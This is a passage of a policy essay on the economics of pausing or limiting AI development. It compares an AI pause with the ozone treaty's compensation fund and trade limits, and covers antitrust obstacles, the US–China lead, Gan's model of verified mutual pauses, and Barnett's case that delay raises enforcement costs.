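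The Multilateral Fund had an initial budget of $160 million for 1991–93. In June 1991 the members raised this to $200 million and welcomed China's announcement that it would join, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined the following year. Industrial countries gave up CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

Countries pledged $5.1 billion between 1991 and 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. This was a bargain for the richer countries. On Sunstein's figures, the United States gained about $2.2 trillion more from the treaty than it would have by acting alone. Even if poorer countries accounted for only 1% of that difference, their participation was worth $22 billion to the United States, more than four times the total pledged.

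However, a fund that governments renew every three years can shrink. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this sum adequate, although only $360 million of it is new money and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). A country that accepts a permanent limit in return for temporary payments risks still being bound by the limit after the payments fall.

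### Trade limits on outsiders

The treaty also made it costly for countries to stay out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from outsiders in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of these from outsiders. Outsiders could avoid the trade bans by following the treaty's limits and reporting their data.

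An invented example shows how the product ban could change a country's decision. A country makes a million refrigerators a year and sells 40% of them to treaty members. It earns $20 on each refrigerator with CFCs and $15 on each one without. If it stays out of the treaty, it can no longer sell to members and earns $12 million on the remaining 600,000. If it joins, it earns $15 million. Joining is more profitable if members buy more than a quarter of its refrigerators, so each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join.

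Trade limits also lower R, the loss to rivals, because factories gain less by moving to a country outside the treaty. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about how much each aim of the trade measures had mattered. Barrett's model predicts that only a few countries will cooperate, but it does not include payments and penalties of this kind.

### Who would lose from limits on AI?

The losers from a limit on AI depend on what it forbids.

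| Group | Pause on training | Narrow capability limit | Limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in AI companies | Lose expected growth | Lose little | Lose existing sales as well |
| Chip makers | Sell fewer new chips, though existing services still need some | Lose little | Lose sales, because agents use a lot of computing |
| Workers | Some AI researchers and data-centre builders lose work, others keep their jobs longer | Virologists and security researchers lose some help | Programmers lose a tool, though some may keep their jobs longer |
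| Patients | Wait longer for cures that need better models | Lose little, unless the limit blocks medical research | Lose little where clinical trials set the pace |
| Poorer countries | Wait longer for cheap expert advice | Lose little, if their institutions can get approval | Lose help where skilled staff are scarce |

Shareholders would be the easiest to compensate, because their losses are in money. But full compensation would be expensive, and if investors expected a refund for every data centre that a limit made unprofitable, they would have less reason to avoid building too many.

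Chip makers could recover some of their losses from a limit by selling the equipment it required, such as chips that report their location or prove what work they are doing. The firms best placed to make these chips might support a rule requiring them, just as some countries backed strict ozone rules because they hoped to sell the replacement chemicals.

Governments can retrain workers who lose their jobs and pay them in the meantime, but no payment can make up for a death that an earlier cure would have prevented. The closest they can come to compensation is to speed up other medical research, for instance by giving laboratories cheap access to existing models and specialised systems.

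Poorer countries could lose a great deal from a pause if better models would have given them medical advice or teaching that they cannot otherwise afford. They would also benefit if the pause prevented a global catastrophe. A fund could pay for their access to existing models, but it would be harder to run than the Multilateral Fund because, unlike the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, nobody can calculate how much a village clinic would have gained from a model that was never trained.

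Compensation also tends to go to those who can block a measure rather than to those who suffer most. Britain compensated slave owners but not the people they had enslaved. With AI, the companies and their investors are in the strongest position to demand payment, and patients and poorer countries are in the weakest.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. If all the companies slowed down together, each would lose less, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less or delay their products. In the United States, the government can bring criminal charges for the most serious violations, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

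The threat of a lawsuit adds to the cost of restraint even if the companies would probably win. Suppose a joint six-month delay costs customers $1 billion, and the companies could owe three times that, or $3 billion. A 10% chance of losing then adds $300 million to the expected cost of the agreement, before legal fees.

An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court would not let them defend the ban on the ground that competition itself was harmful.

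Courts have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also use an agreement to keep safer products off the market, as the US government accused carmakers of doing with pollution controls. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, analysts similarly attribute the calls by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to a wish to preserve their companies' market dominance. The newspaper has its own reasons to distrust the executives, but an agreement among the leading companies could keep prices high. However, a slowdown that applied only to those companies would also help smaller competitors catch up.

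Companies have some lawful ways around the problem. A company can announce its own delay and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did in November, but it has no promise that they will. Companies can generally lobby together for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt safety talks from antitrust law while still barring companies from discussing prices or dividing up customers.

Even with an exemption, a voluntary slowdown might fail. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) that competing incentives within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely. A binding rule would deal with both problems inside the United States.

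### How much of its lead could the United States spend?

A binding American rule would still leave China free to continue. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not halt AI development without losing its edge to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead.

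The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones, partly by training their models on the answers of American models (distillation). If American progress stopped, they would gradually run out of things to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this effect. Let u be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then,

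catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A follower that copies nothing closes a six-month lead in six months, but one that gets four-fifths of its progress from copying (u = 4) takes about 12. Gan chose the amount of copying to match the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the formula shows how a short lead could last a year but is not separate evidence that it would. In a version of the full model where copying supplies only 41% of the follower's initial progress, the catch-up time falls to 7.6 months.

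A pause would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. The AI Futures Project thinks this could even increase the American lead later, because at present China might steal a very powerful model soon after an American company trained it. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

Other American rules could make the world less safe if China raced ahead. Gan tested several in a scenario where a race is extremely dangerous, under two assumptions about how the danger ends.

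| What the leading country does while the follower races | Chance of global catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
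| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The risk ceiling and the rule on older models delay the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is very powerful. This gives the follower time to draw close, with AI that is equally powerful but backed by less safety research. In the middle column, Gan assumes that whichever country finishes first can protect the world from the other's AI, and the pause looks good mainly because of this assumption. Without it, slowing down alone achieves little.

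Ordinary regulation may not make a country lose its lead. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing had regulated AI. This is evidence against the view that any regulation makes a country fall behind. It is weaker evidence that a country could safely pause, because a pause slows companies on purpose.

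### How long could both countries hold back?

If the United States and China both paused, neither would fall behind the other. Gan gives each country the following payoffs, in invented units that combine survival, power and the cost of development.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country gets a payoff of 1.0 if both race and 2.5 if both pause. A country that pauses while the other races gets only 0.6. But a country that races in secret while the other keeps its word gets 3.2, so the countries need a way to catch cheating.

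In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Countries no longer have an incentive to cheat once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. But inspections cost money, and neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's main estimate of inspection costs, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of discovery only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months to find the cheating.

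Inspectors have less time as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Cooperation therefore lasts until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

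| Cost of monitoring | Time inspectors need | Cooperation lasts until | If restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 | Month 25.4 |
| Main case | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | 13.8 months | Never starts | Never starts |

Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start, because inspectors would need 13.8 months and have only 12. Halving it allows cooperation through month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up.

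The two countries could also promise to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's example, this makes cooperation safer and extends it to month 25.5.

The exact months depend on invented payoffs, and some of Gan's assumptions favor cooperation. A 32% chance of discovery may be enough to discourage a calculating government, but a country that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. A cautious government that insisted on a 90% chance of discovery would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That would cost about 5.2 units for a gain of 1.5, so it would not be worthwhile even at half the cost.

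Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the risk that inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an international slowdown is technically feasible, and discusses the objection that countries would refuse inspections that might leak trade secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, although missiles are easier to count than computations.

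Greater danger does not always make cooperation easier. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from the scenario where a full-speed race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart the race is therefore not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. With these risks and the main monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

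### Would China accept a mutual pause?

A mutual pause would keep China behind. Chinese experts quoted by Qi think that Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are both trying to contain China. In Gan's model, an unequal deal makes cooperation more fragile. If the leader expects 60% of the power after a contested race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and cooperation lasts only until month 2.9.

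The United States could offer China something in return, as richer countries offered poorer ones under the ozone treaty. Advanced chips would be a risky offer because they would also speed up a secret programme. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Access to models running in monitored data centres would be safer, if China were willing to depend on them.

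Trade limits would give an agreement's members more power over most other countries than over China. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so members could refuse to supply outsiders. China can make its own AI chips, although a shortage of the best ones would still slow it down.

In the second half of 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed eager for a deal to slow AI down. In July, Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down and was building a rival body for governing AI. In September, the experts Forlini (2026) interviewed for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* expected no agreement when the two presidents met. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was also doubtful but did not rule out an agreement, since fear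 of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda.

Forecasts about one meeting are weak evidence about what either government would accept after a serious accident. American beliefs about China may also be wrong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents evidence that the idea of a race misrepresents China's priorities and has made cooperation harder. But Gan's model assumes that both governments prefer a mutual pause to a race. If either does not, cheaper inspections will not produce an agreement.

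### Does waiting make restraint more expensive?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that if governments wait until they are more worried about AI before they negotiate, they may lose the ability to restrain it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed, which would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models. Such a ban is easiest to enforce while training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres.

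Better training methods could undermine the ban. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model now takes 100 times more compute than the agreement allows, a developer could train it within the limit after about four years at the slow rate, or about 14 months at the fast rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspect ever smaller groups of chips, unless they restricted research on better methods. Smuggled chips and techniques for training one model across many small sites would make inspections harder.

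Enforcement would cost much more once someone had trained a dangerous model. A model that took thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and its weights may fit on a portable hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a foreign government that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to watch many small sites for people running the model, as well as large ones for people training new models.

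Barnett also expects the most visible costs of restraint to grow as businesses, armed forces and households come to depend on AI. This dependence matters most if governments have to restrict existing models as well as training. By then, companies will have more money to spend on lobbying, and investors will have bet more on further progress.

Suppose existing AI services are worth $500 billion a year today and will be worth $5 trillion a year in five years, and that a year's progress adds $100 billion at either point. A one-year pause on training costs $100 billion whenever it happens. If governments also have to switch off half the existing services for that year, the total cost is $350 billion today but $2.6 trillion in five years.

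Waiting has some advantages. Engineers may develop cheaper ways to monitor chips, which would make cooperation last longer in Gan's model, and evidence of danger or job losses could increase public support for limits. Barnett classifies company influence and governments' refusal of inspections as reversible. But the spread of better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can predict when they will make restraint unworkable.

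For this reason Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and paying for research on monitoring now, even if they aren't ready to limit AI. These steps would cost relatively little, and the research could produce the cheaper inspections that a long pause would depend on. But Barnett also recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. Small companies and poorer countries would then depend on data centres they don't own, and could fairly ask for guaranteed access at a fixed price in return.
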